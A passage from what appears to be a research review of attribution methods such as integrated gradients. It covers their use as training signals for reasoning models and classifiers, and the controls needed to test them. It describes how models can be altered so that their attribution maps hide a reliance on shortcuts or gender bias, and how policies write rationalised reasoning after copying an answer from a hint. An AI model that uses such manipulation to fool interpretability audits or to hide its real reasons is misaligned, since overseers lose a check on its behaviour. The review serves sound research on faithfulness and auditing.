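| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% → 45.6% | −4.5% | 43.4% → 45.0% | −7.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.4% → 33.8% | −8.4% | 33.0% → 33.5% | −2.6% |

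The paper's headline figures, accuracy gains of up to 4.7% and outputs up to 18% shorter, come from the smallest model with greedy decoding. The 4.7% is a relative gain, equal to 2.1 percentage points, and all of it comes from AIME 2024, a test with 30 questions. The model went from 8 correct answers to 12 on that test, while its scores on the other five fell slightly on average.

The sampling results are more reliable because they average over many answers per question. They show smaller gains, but accuracy rose for all four models.

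### Controls and the meaning of consistency

Wang and colleagues also trained the 1.5B model on other selections of text of roughly similar size.

| Training text | Greedy accuracy | Greedy length (tokens) | Sampling accuracy | Sampling length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 44.8% | 16,520 | 50.9% | 10,043 |
| Random segments | 45.1% | 15,138 | 50.8% | 10,117 |
| Tokens with the highest signed IG | 45.2% | 14,747 | 50.3% | 9,876 |
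| Tokens with the highest absolute IG | 46.1% | 14,612 | 50.8% | 9,495 |
| Strong segments, any consistency | 46.9% | 14,715 | 51.4% | 9,466 |
| Strong segments, consistency up to 0.8 | 46.9% | 13,506 | 51.7% | 9,388 |

With greedy decoding, random segments gave nearly half of the reduction in length but little of the gain in accuracy, so strength seems to select useful text. Choosing segments by IG also worked better than choosing them by perplexity, entropy or their immediate effect on the model's confidence. The closest alternative was to train on everything up to the first correct solution, which needs no gradients. It reached 46.2% accuracy with greedy decoding and 51.0% with sampling. Deleting the unselected segments from the traces, instead of leaving them as context, lowered accuracy to 43.9% and 49.2%.

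The consistency filter mainly shortened the greedy outputs. It did not improve greedy accuracy, and it raised sampling accuracy by only 0.3 points, a difference that another training run could easily reverse. The filter also reduced the amount of training text, so a fair control would drop the same number of strong segments at random.

Wang and colleagues interpret moderate consistency as a sign of reflective reasoning, in which the model weighs possibilities and corrects itself. They interpret very high consistency as a sign of shallow reasoning. Several of their checks support part of this:

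- Strong segments with moderate consistency raised the model's rate of correct answers more than other segments did, when the researchers stopped the reasoning after each segment and sampled 32 answers.
- Of the segments excluded for high consistency, 72% came after the first segment to reach the correct answer, where a model often just restates its result.
- A language model judged 26% of the important segments to be unfinished thoughts, compared with 49% of the unimportant ones. The important segments also repeated earlier text less.

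These results suggest that the filter removes text that adds little, but they don't show that the remaining text is reflective, because nobody labelled the segments for reflection. The important segments were also more predictable than the others, which the researchers attribute to problem understanding, deduction and calculation. Routine calculation would fit that finding at least as well as self-correction does.

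Numerical error and noise from the path can also produce large scores with mixed signs. A consistency above 0.8 means that more than 90% of the total absolute score has the same sign. A segment of one token always has a consistency of 1, while a long segment with random signs would have a consistency near 0. The filter has no lower limit, so it would keep that long segment if its scores were large enough. A direct test would have people label segments as reflection, calculation or restatement, and then compare the consistency of segments of similar length.

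Both measures also discard the direction of a segment's total effect. If we reverse every sign in the first example, the scores become (−0.3, 0.2, −0.2, 0.1). The segment now lowers the score of the correct answer overall, but its strength is still 0.4 and its consistency 0.25, so the method treats it the same way. The model may then learn to write text that leads it away from the correct answer.

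Absolute scores worked better than signed ones when the researchers selected single tokens. But that comparison doesn't show which segments with a negative total score were useful detours and which were mistakes. Training with and without these segments would be a simple way to find out whether they help.

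## Attributions as rewards in reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on selected segments trains a model to imitate existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, writes its own answers. A checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. An answer can have thousands of tokens but usually gets only one reward. This creates the credit-assignment problem of working out which tokens contributed to the reward.

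GRPO, a common training method for reasoning models, samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It gives every token in an answer the same credit, called the advantage, without trying to work out which tokens contributed to the reward. If the policy makes a false start and recovers, training reinforces the false start as strongly as the recovery.

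Attribution can divide a reward among the words of an answer. Suppose a reward model gives the answer "So maybe it's 50" a reward of 1, and an attribution method scores the four words 0.1, −0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. The table shows four ways to distribute the reward.

| Rule | So | maybe | it's | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
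| In proportion to absolute scores | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Softmax of the scores | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

A softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so every share is positive. "Maybe" lowered the reward model's score, but the last three rules all give it a positive reward, and the rule that uses absolute scores gives it twice as much as it gives "So".

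### Process-to-Token attribution

The token-reward method of Wu and colleagues, Process-to-Token (P2T), starts with a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of thought. In the October 2026 version of their paper, a token's influence is the amount by which the step's reward $R$ falls when a null token, one with as little meaning as possible, takes its place:

$$I_i = R(E) - R(E_{i \leftarrow \varnothing}).$$

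$E$ stands for the embeddings of all the tokens up to the end of the step. Computing the influences exactly takes an extra run of the reward model for every token. P2T instead estimates them all from one forward and one backward pass:

$$I_i \approx (e_i - e_\varnothing) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} R(E).$$

This is IG with one integration step ($m = 1$) and the null token as the baseline, summed over the token's embedding. With more steps, moving only token $i$ would give exactly $I_i$, but moving all the tokens together, as standard IG does, generally would not. With one step, both paths give the same score because the only gradient is taken at the finished text.

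P2T then converts the influences into weights and adds a bonus to the step's reward $R_s$:

$$w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j |I_j|}, \qquad R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s .$$

With the default $\eta = 0.5$, the four words in the example get rewards of 1.05, 1.10, 1.05 and 1.30. Training adds each token's reward to its GRPO advantage, which still depends on whether the final answer was correct.

A one-step estimate can miss a feature whose effect has saturated, and the weights only partly correct this. If the reward model's final output has flattened out, all the gradients shrink by the same factor, which cancels in the weights. The error remains when some tokens have saturated and others haven't. For example, let the reward be $f(x_1) + 0.1x_2$, where $f$ is the one-variable network from the first section, both inputs are 2 and the null value is 0. Replacing $x_1$ lowers the reward by 1 and replacing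 $x_2$ lowers it by 0.2, so the weights should be 0.83 and 0.17. The estimated influences are 0 and 0.2, so $x_2$ gets all the weight. Wu and colleagues don't compare their estimates with exact replacement, so we don't know how often this happens.

### What the token weights contribute

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, after training with different rewards. Before training it was 27.3%.

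| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO with final-answer reward only | 48.0% |
| Plus the step reward, equal for all tokens in a step | 50.6% |
| Plus P2T, padding token as null | 53.8% |
| P2T, average embedding of the vocabulary as null | 52.5% |
| P2T, zero embedding as null | 51.4% |
| P2T, end-of-turn token as null | 50.3% |
| P2T with signed scores | 52.6% |
| P2T with the weakest of three process reward models | 50.0% |

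The step reward accounts for 2.6 points of P2T's 5.8-point gain, and the token weights account for the other 3.2. P2T beat GRPO in all 40 model-benchmark combinations that Wu and colleagues tried, which is strong evidence that the method as a whole helps.

The evidence that the weights identify the right tokens is weaker. The weights in a step sum to 1, so in a step of 100 tokens the bonuses add up to $0.5R_s$, compared with the $100R_s$ that the tokens receive anyway. Even if a few tokens get most of the bonus, a 3.2-point gain in accuracy from such a small addition is surprising. Wu and colleagues report neither the obvious control, random weights, nor the variation between training runs.

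The choice of null token mattered as much as the weights did. With the end-of-turn token, P2T did slightly worse than the step reward alone. Wu and colleagues explain that this token marks a response as complete, and the reward model's score depends partly on completeness, so inserting the token adds information instead of removing it. The padding token almost never occurs inside a response. It had worked badly as a baseline for BERT-like models, but Qwen models also use it to mark boundaries between documents, so the reward model has a trained embedding for it.

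The signed version adds the bonus for tokens that raised the reward and subtracts it for tokens that lowered it. Wu and colleagues suggest that this version did worse because the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance. But ignoring signs can give the largest penalty in a bad step to a token that made the reward less negative. If the reward in the example were −1 instead of 1, "50", which has a positive score, would get −1.30. The signed version would give it −0.70. The two versions differ by only 1.2 points, so the experiment doesn't show that signs are useless.

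### Attributing a judge's verdict

*Grad2Reward* applies the same idea to open-ended tasks, such as medical advice, where no program can check the answer. A judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion in a list. A token's attribution is its embedding times the gradient of the verdict's log-probability, which is one-step IG with a zero baseline. A softmax turns the attributions into shares of the reward.

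The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. With this judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 44.5 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Replacing the judge with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the score only to 45.9. Ordinary GRPO reached 39.5.

Only criteria that the answer meets produce token rewards. If the answer fails to mention a dangerous side effect, for example, the reward for that criterion is zero, so there is nothing to distribute among the tokens. Attribution can penalize tokens only when the criterion describes a fault and so has a negative reward.

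The paper also tests the size of the gradient alone, without the embedding, and concludes that this also beats GRPO. But the GRPO row in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Compared with the GRPO scores in the main results, the two size-based versions do better on two datasets and worse on two. On HealthBench they score 38.7 and 38.0.

This correction strengthens the case for the full method. All three versions use the same training procedure and differ only in their scores, so the gain on HealthBench can't come from splitting the reward alone. P2T has no such control. The result is also consistent with P2T's finding on signs, because the softmax gives a token with a negative score a small positive share rather than a penalty.

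### Attention, Shapley values and SHAP

Earlier methods for splitting rewards didn't use gradients. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used attention weights, which determine how a language model combines information from different tokens. Each token received a share of the reward proportional to its weight in the last layer of the reward model. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

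In a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 5.78 when the whole reward came at the end, 6.44 when it was split equally among tokens and 6.55 when it was split by attention weight. Most of the gain therefore came from spreading the reward out rather than from weighting it by attention. Attention mattered more when the task was to write positive film reviews, where the averages were 7.21, 6.60 and 8.32 respectively. Attention weights are never negative, so good and bad parts of an answer get rewards of the same sign. Chan and colleagues suggest that DeepLIFT might fix this, though it takes more compute.

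*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the reward among parts of the answer using Shapley values, which can be negative. It computes them by blanking out parts of the answer and running the reward model on what remains. In one film review, the words "disturbing to sit through" received negative rewards and "moving" received a large positive one.

Exact Shapley values take $2^N$ runs for $N$ parts, or 1,024 for ten parts. SCAR uses an approximation whose compute grows with the square of $N$, and divides longer answers into phrases or sentences instead of tokens. In a summarisation task, dividing by phrase earned more reward per GPU-hour than any of the alternatives, but dividing by token earned less than attention did.

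SCAR's final reward for summarisation was 4.35, compared with 1.60 for ordinary training and 1.68 for equal shares. A separate judge model, which training didn't optimise for, preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time. The method needs a reward model that gives sensible scores to text with gaps. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out programs that only check a final answer.

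Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried SHAP and LIME in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. The table shows the average test reward on two dialogue datasets.

| Reward for training | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 5.94 | 4.35 |
| Attention | 6.24 | 4.42 |
| SHAP | 5.91 | 4.46 |
| LIME | 5.86 | 4.46 |
| SHAP and LIME, tuned | 6.58 | 4.51 |
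| SHAP, LIME and attention, tuned | 5.74 | 4.44 |

For the tuned versions, a search over 25 short training runs chose how much weight to give each set of scores. Adding attention should not have hurt, because the search could have set its weight to zero. Koo and colleagues conclude that the search probably didn't try enough combinations of weights. Some of the best combination's lead may therefore be luck.

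The table below compares the five approaches.

| Method | What the scores explain | Extra computation | Can penalise part of a good answer | Token rewards sum to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2T | A step's score | One backward pass per step | No | No |
| Grad2Reward | A verdict on one criterion | One backward pass per criterion met | No | Yes |
| Attention | The answer's score | Almost none | No | Yes |
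| SCAR | The answer's score | Runs grow with the square of the number of parts | Yes | Yes |
| SHAP or LIME | The answer's score | Many runs on masked copies | No, because of the softmax | Yes |

### When the best policy stays the same

Changing a reward can change which policy is best. A bonus for every polite word, for example, would favour a policy that wrote little else. Splitting a reward avoids this if the token rewards $r_t$ always sum to the original reward $r(x, y)$ for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Then, for every policy $\pi$,

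$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big],$$

so the policy with the highest expected total is the same before and after the split.

The papers on attention, SCAR and SHAP all prove versions of this result. Chan and colleagues rely on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, which allows any extra reward of the form $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $s$ is the text before a token and $s'$ the text after it. But their $\Phi$ includes the reward of the finished answer, which also depends on what the policy writes next, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The argument from equal totals gives the same conclusion without the theorem.

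The guarantee holds for any split, even a random one, so it is not evidence that the attributions are right. It also covers only the best possible policy, and training may stop at a worse one. A good split can help training by making the useful tokens easier to find.

P2T does not meet the condition. Each token receives the step reward $R_s$ plus a bonus, so a step of $N$ tokens receives $(N + \eta)R_s$ in total. When $R_s$ is positive, longer steps receive more. Wu and colleagues don't claim that the best policy stays the same.

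Full IG scores would not automatically sum to the answer's reward either, because they sum to that reward minus the baseline's. If the baseline is a row of padding tokens as long as the answer, its reward may vary with length, and training could then favour answers of a certain length. Rescaling the scores so that they sum to the original reward would prevent this.

### The reward model's reasons

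All five approaches attribute the output of a reward model or judge. Their scores help explain why an answer got its reward, but not why the policy wrote it. Suppose a prompt contains a hint that a shop will earn $50, and the policy takes the answer from the hint and then writes a calculation to match. A process reward model may give the calculation a high score, and P2T may give the largest bonus to "10 × 5". The policy's reason was the hint, which gets no token reward because the policy didn't write it.

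This gap remains even when the judge is a copy of the policy. The attributions then explain how an earlier version of the policy graded a finished text, which is a different task from writing it.

Token rewards also can't correct errors that the judge misses. *Grad2Reward* presents an answer about malaria drugs as an example of high factual accuracy. The answer describes chloroquine as ineffective against one of the two main malaria parasites, but a few lines later as effective against most strains of malaria. If the judge approves such an answer, attribution still distributes the reward across its tokens.

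### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

A reward can also target the policy's own computation. *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) rewards a chain of thought when the answer depends on it. For each answer, the method weakens the influence of the whole chain of thought by adding a negative number to the policy's attention scores for every reasoning token. It then adjusts these numbers over 200 optimisation steps to make the answer likely again. The answer needs the tokens whose attention has to recover, and the reward is meant to be higher when more of the reasoning is needed.

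The printed formula has the opposite effect. It divides each final value by its starting value, so a token that stays suppressed scores 1 and a fully restored token scores 0. The formula probably leaves out a subtraction from 1.

In the first experiments, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward shortened the reasoning by 44% on GSM8K and 46% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of questions with at least one correct answer in four attempts hardly changed. But a simple penalty on length might have done the same, and this version of the paper didn't test faithfulness. Höth and colleagues acknowledge that influence on the answer is necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. They also warn that the reward may discourage phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink", which help a model correct itself.

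In a revised version, Höth and colleagues controlled for length by training three other models and comparing them with models trained under length penalties of varying strength. At similar length and accuracy, their models changed their answers 3.9 to 4.0 percentage points more often when a mistake was planted in the reasoning. They also mentioned a planted hint 5.7 to 7.7 points more often. This is better evidence than the shorter texts, because the training doesn't directly reward mentioning hints. But the gains are modest compared with how often models omit hints.

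### Rewarding agreement with an annotated region

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains models that reason about images. For each of about 8,000 questions, a box marks the part of the image that matters for the answer. The model earns one reward for a correct answer, another for the right format, and a third equal to the fraction of its saliency map's total score that falls inside the box.

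Gong and colleagues make the map without IG, by adding up the direct contributions of image patches to the answer through the model's attention. They count only contributions that pass through the reasoning tokens, and drop negative ones. They chose this method because it needs no extra passes through the model, and they concede that gradient-based or perturbation-based maps may be more faithful. In deletion tests on captioned photographs, their maps beat six alternatives, which did not include IG, but in insertion tests other methods sometimes did better.

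Some work treats a high share of attribution inside a human-drawn box as a sign of faithful reasoning, although agreement with human judgement doesn't measure faithfulness. A policy that uses real evidence outside the box, such as the water around a boat, loses reward.

The effect on accuracy also seems small. Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, retrained Saliency-R1 on a newer model and tested it on 25 benchmarks. The retrained model averaged 63.6, compared with 63.5 for a model trained without a saliency reward.

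Berger and colleagues propose using the policy's own text to choose the region. A separate model locates the objects mentioned in each reasoning step, and the policy gets a higher reward when its attention is concentrated on them. This version averaged 64.3.

A policy can earn this reward by attending to what it mentions or by mentioning what it already attends to. To find out which had happened, the researchers gave the model the same texts before and after training. In the two attention heads that the reward measured, the share of attention on the mentioned regions was 0.462 both times. Across all the heads in that layer, it rose only from 0.612 to 0.621. The reasoning changed much more, shrinking from 230 tokens to 150 on average and referring to larger parts of the image.

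## What optimising an attribution does to its meaning

When Berger and colleagues rewarded a model for attending to the objects it mentioned, its text changed far more than its attention did. The same can happen with any attribution used as a training target, because training reinforces any change that improves the score.

Suppose that among networks trained only on labels, those whose attribution maps highlight a watermark usually rely on it, so the map is a useful warning. Adding a penalty on the watermark's attribution favours any network whose map doesn't highlight the watermark, including networks that still rely on it. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) describes this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimise it.

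The risk is greatest when the attributions come from the model being trained. P2T's token rewards come from a separate reward model, so the policy can't alter the gradients used to compute them, though it can learn to write text that scores well.

### Changing the map without changing the predictions

A classifier usually computes a logit, or raw score, for each class, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show that the gradients of the logits can be almost anything, whatever the classifier predicts. Let $f_i(x)$ be the logit of class $i$, and add the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. The new probabilities are

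$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{f_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{f_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g} e^{f_i}}{e^{g}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i .$$

The factor $e^g$ cancels, so every probability stays the same. But the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of $g$:

$$\nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla g .$$

IG is linear, so adding $g$ to every logit adds the IG scores of $g$ to each logit's scores. Since $g$ is unrestricted, we can choose $g = h - f_i$ for any function $h$. Logit $i$ then becomes $h$, and its attribution map becomes the map of $h$.

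For example, suppose a network tells dogs from cats using a watermark $w$ and a shape $s$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). The second network in the table adds $g = -2w$ to both logits.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | $2w + s$ | $s$ |
| Cat logit | 0 | $-2w$ |
| IG scores of $w$ and $s$ for the dog logit | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| IG scores for the dog logit minus the cat logit | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
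| IG scores for the probability of "dog" | (0.30, 0.15) | (0.30, 0.15) |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "dog" without the watermark | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A penalty on the square of the watermark's score for the dog logit would fall from 4 in the first network to 0 in the second, although both networks rely on the watermark equally. Training can easily move from the first network to the second. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits, so a shift that preserves this difference doesn't change the task loss.

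Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, showed this effect by applying Grad-CAM to VGG19, a standard image classifier. After a shift of this kind, the maps for the logits highlighted the top left corner of the image whether the class was "soccer ball", "maze" or a breed of dog, while the maps for the probabilities stayed the same. Lerma and Lucas also note that further training on the task would not remove the shift, because the loss doesn't depend on it.

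### Which output to explain

Attributing probabilities avoids this problem because $g$ cancels before we take any gradient. The two networks compute the same probabilities, so by implementation invariance their IG scores are the same. $g$ also cancels in the difference between two logits. Ross and colleagues penalised gradients of log-probabilities, and Liu and Avci penalised attributions of a toxicity probability, so adding $g$ to every logit could not have lowered either penalty.

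Deletion tests can also mislead if they track the logit. Deleting the watermark lowers the dog logit from 3 to 1 in the first network but leaves it at 1 in the second, so the test would confirm the second network's misleading map. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking probabilities or accuracy instead.

Probabilities saturate when a classifier is confident, and small irregularities in the network can then dominate the map. This may be why Bastings and colleagues found planted words less reliably when they explained probabilities. The difference between two logits avoids the softmax's saturation, but the user has to choose the rival class. For a training penalty, the logit difference seems the better choice if there is an obvious rival.

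Logit maps are often informative even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because ordinary training happens to make each logit a rough model of what images of its class look like. They tested this by training networks on small photographs with penalties that improved or worsened this implicit model. Maps from the improved networks were better for finding pixels whose removal did little harm to accuracy, and maps from the worsened network were the least useful. Yet the worsened network classified 74.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 72.2% for one of the improved networks, so high accuracy does not guarantee good maps.

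### How easily attributions move

Equal probabilities guarantee equal IG scores for those probabilities, but nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee nearly equal scores. Adding a ripple such as $\varepsilon \sin(mx)$ changes a function by at most $\varepsilon$, but it can change the slope by as much as $m\varepsilon$, which grows without limit as $m$ increases. When there is only one feature, IG averages away most of this change in slope, because the score must equal the change in output.

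With two features, this protection can fail. Adding the ripple $0.01\sin(100(x_1 - x_2))$ never changes the output by more than 0.01, but with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), it changes the IG scores by 1 and −1. These changes cancel, so a completeness check would not detect them.

Small changes to the input can also alter a map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested plain gradients, DeepLIFT and IG on 512 photographs that a network classified correctly. After random changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel, too small for a person to notice, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels were still in the top 1,000. Changes designed to alter the map had a much larger effect. Neither kind of change altered the predicted label. IG was the most robust of the three methods.

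The overlap figure makes the random changes look worse than they were, since the maps kept roughly the same overall shape. Ghorbani and colleagues also argue that such results don't show that the attribution methods are broken. Each map may correctly describe the network at its own input, in which case the network's own behaviour changes abruptly between inputs.

Altering the model threatens an audit more directly. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, modified BERT classifiers so that their gradients pointed to irrelevant words. The altered models matched the originals' predictions for 99% of film reviews and 98% of sentence pairs in a test of logical inference. The table shows how often the first word of the text, which is rarely important, received the highest score.

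| Task and method | Original | Altered | Altered, with extra fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, gradient times input | 8.3% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Film reviews, IG | 2.2% | 2.8% | 47.8% |
| Sentence pairs, gradient times input | 0.6% | 98.3% | 99.4% |
| Sentence pairs, IG | 0.3% | 2.5% | 5.6% |

The first alteration had almost no effect on IG. In another test, a classifier that sorted biographies into surgeons and physicians relied heavily on gender. The alteration lowered the gradient-based score of gender pronouns from 15% above the average word's to 56% below it, but their IG score was still 54% above average. An auditor using IG would have been more likely to notice the bias.

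Wang, Tuyls and colleagues credit implementation invariance for IG's resistance, since the original and altered models were nearly equivalent. But the axiom requires equal outputs on every input, and models that agree on real sentences may differ on the blends between a baseline and a sentence. The 47.8% result shows that IG's resistance has limits. In that case, accuracy on film reviews fell only from 92.7% to 92.4%.

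### Human importance maps and random ones

These results show that a map can change without the behaviour changing, but training on maps may still improve behaviour. The best-known test case is Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), which Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Taking a HINT* (2019). It trains models to answer questions about images. Such models often guess from the question alone, for example answering "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas.

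HINT uses maps made by people who sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer a question about it. These maps cover about 6% of the training data. The loss penalises the model whenever its gradients rank two image regions in the opposite order from the human map.

The main test was VQA-CP, a dataset in which the most common answers differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to "What sport...?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test. HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7%, and Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the model was "right for the right reasons". There is some reason to doubt this, because in their own measurements the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human maps rose only from 0.007 to 0.06.

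Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with maps that should not have helped. Some were human maps inverted so that irrelevant regions scored highest, and others were random. The table gives average accuracy over five runs.

| Maps used in training | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | Standard dataset, validation |
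|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 61.3% |
| Inverted | 71.2% | 48.0% | 60.3% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 59.5% |
| Random, redrawn every epoch | 71.9% | 48.1% | 59.4% |

On the VQA-CP test, the human maps had no detectable advantage. Versions trained with different maps were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions. Similarly, a second method, SCR, scored 49.1% with human cues and 49.2% with irrelevant ones.

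Shrestha and colleagues explain that the extra loss disturbs training enough for the model to forget which answers are common. To check this, they dropped the maps and added a term that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero on 1% of the training data. The model trained this way reached 48.9% accuracy.

They also treat the fall in training accuracy as a sign of poor reasoning. This is much weaker evidence than the random maps, because a model that stopped guessing from the question would also lose accuracy on data where guessing works.

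The human maps had some effect on which image regions the model relied on. HINT's most influential region was among the three most relevant ones for 29.8% of its correct answers, a higher share than with inverted or random maps. But this effect didn't produce the gain in accuracy.

### Controls in work from 2026

Dembinsky and colleagues tested attribution penalties on pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. In training, a coloured patch, the type of background or a colour tint often matched the label. At test time, these shortcuts were assigned at random. The penalties increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they increased accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

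The researchers chose each penalty's strength by accuracy on this same test, so even 1.6 may be too high. Training on pictures with everything except the clothing blanked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This method uses the same clothing outlines, but changes what the network can learn from instead of what its map looks like.

The study also checked whether the improvement from penalising plain gradients during training carried over to other attribution methods. Maps from SmoothGrad and IG improved similarly, while those from LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the picture improved less. IG is therefore not a very independent check on a gradient penalty.

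In one case with the coloured patch, accuracy, reliance on the clothing and the maps all improved, but the score on a deletion-type faithfulness test got worse. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the model's behaviour had. The plain-gradient maps were computed from logits, so a shift in the logits could account for part of the gap. Repeating the evaluation with probabilities would show how much of the gap it accounts for.

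The study leaves training on uninformative maps to future work, so it has no equivalent of the random maps used to test HINT. *Where Not to Learn* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has none either, but it includes two controls that use the same object outlines without an attribution loss. One blanks out backgrounds at random, and the other swaps them between pictures. Over six combinations of model and dataset, the paper's method averaged 68.6%, and the controls averaged 67.6% and 67.4%. The method was the best of the three in only half of the combinations. Most of the outlines' benefit therefore seems to be available without attributions.

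Chen and colleagues also trained an agent that taps buttons on a phone screen. It succeeded 89.2% of the time with their method, 87.7% with an ordinary reward for correct taps, 86.2% with the target boxes used only to alter the screenshots, and 84.6% with standard training. These figures would fit a test of 65 tasks, in which case each method solved one more task than the next. Each result comes from a single run. The reward for correct taps improved performance while the agent's maps matched the targets less often, so behaviour can also improve without the maps looking better.

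Some evidence suggests that the content of a map can matter. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), replacing the default guide maps with human-labelled ones raised accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 39.0% to 45.4% in one case and from 46.6% to 56.8% in another. If the maps acted only by disturbing training, better maps should not have helped this much. But the human labels also add information about where the objects are, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that information from the effect of the attribution loss.

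Studies of language models are also inconsistent in their use of controls. The study that used IG to select reasoning segments included random segments as a control, but P2T has no equivalent control.

### Replies to the problem

One reply is to train for attributions that are hard to move. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) asks for a small loss and for IG scores of that loss that stay close when the data change slightly. This constrains behaviour as well as maps. With a common baseline, completeness gives

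$$|\ell(x) - \ell(x')| = \Big|\sum_i \big(\mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x')\big)\Big| \le \sum_i \big|\mathrm{IG}_i(x) - \mathrm{IG}_i(x')\big| ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $x'$ is a slightly changed input. If the scores stay close, the loss must too. But a network that always relies on a watermark can have perfectly stable scores, so stability doesn't make its reasons better.

Another approach is to base the training signal on measured outputs instead of gradients. Chen and colleagues cover parts of the image and penalise the model if a region outside the object is enough to support the answer. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses measured outputs, without human maps, to keep a model's evidence consistent when an image is transformed. A model can't satisfy such a penalty by changing only its gradients, although it may learn to treat covered images differently from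 normal ones.

The most convincing reply is a behavioural test on data where the shortcut fails. Ross and colleagues' penalty passed such a test on Decoy MNIST by a wide margin, so gradient penalties can work. But HINT also passed this kind of test, and the random maps showed that its gain had another cause.

### What a claim of better reasoning needs

A claim that attribution feedback improved a model's reasons therefore needs several controls, because each leaves some explanations open.

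| Control | Explanation it tests | Studies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Random or inverted maps with the same loss | Any disturbance of training would have helped | Shrestha and colleagues |
| The same maps without an attribution loss | The extra annotations helped, not the attributions | Dembinsky and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Test data where the shortcut fails | The map changed but the behaviour didn't | Selvaraju and colleagues; Shrestha and colleagues; Dembinsky and colleagues |
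| Attribution methods not used in training | Only the optimised map improved | Dembinsky and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Several training runs | The gain was luck | Shrestha and colleagues; Dembinsky and colleagues; Chen and colleagues (images only) |

The attribution methods in the fourth row should include one that works by covering parts of the input, and any gradient-based maps should explain probabilities or logit differences. Researchers should tune the controls as thoroughly as the method.

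Studies of human readers need an equivalent of the random map, because any map might make people pay more attention to the task. *Sparks of Explainability* includes such a control and notes that earlier studies lacked one.

Random maps are the easiest of these controls to run, since they require no annotation and only a few more training runs. For token rewards, researchers could shuffle the weights within each reasoning step. This would preserve the total reward and the spread of the weights, so any advantage of the original weights over the shuffled ones would have to come from which tokens received them.
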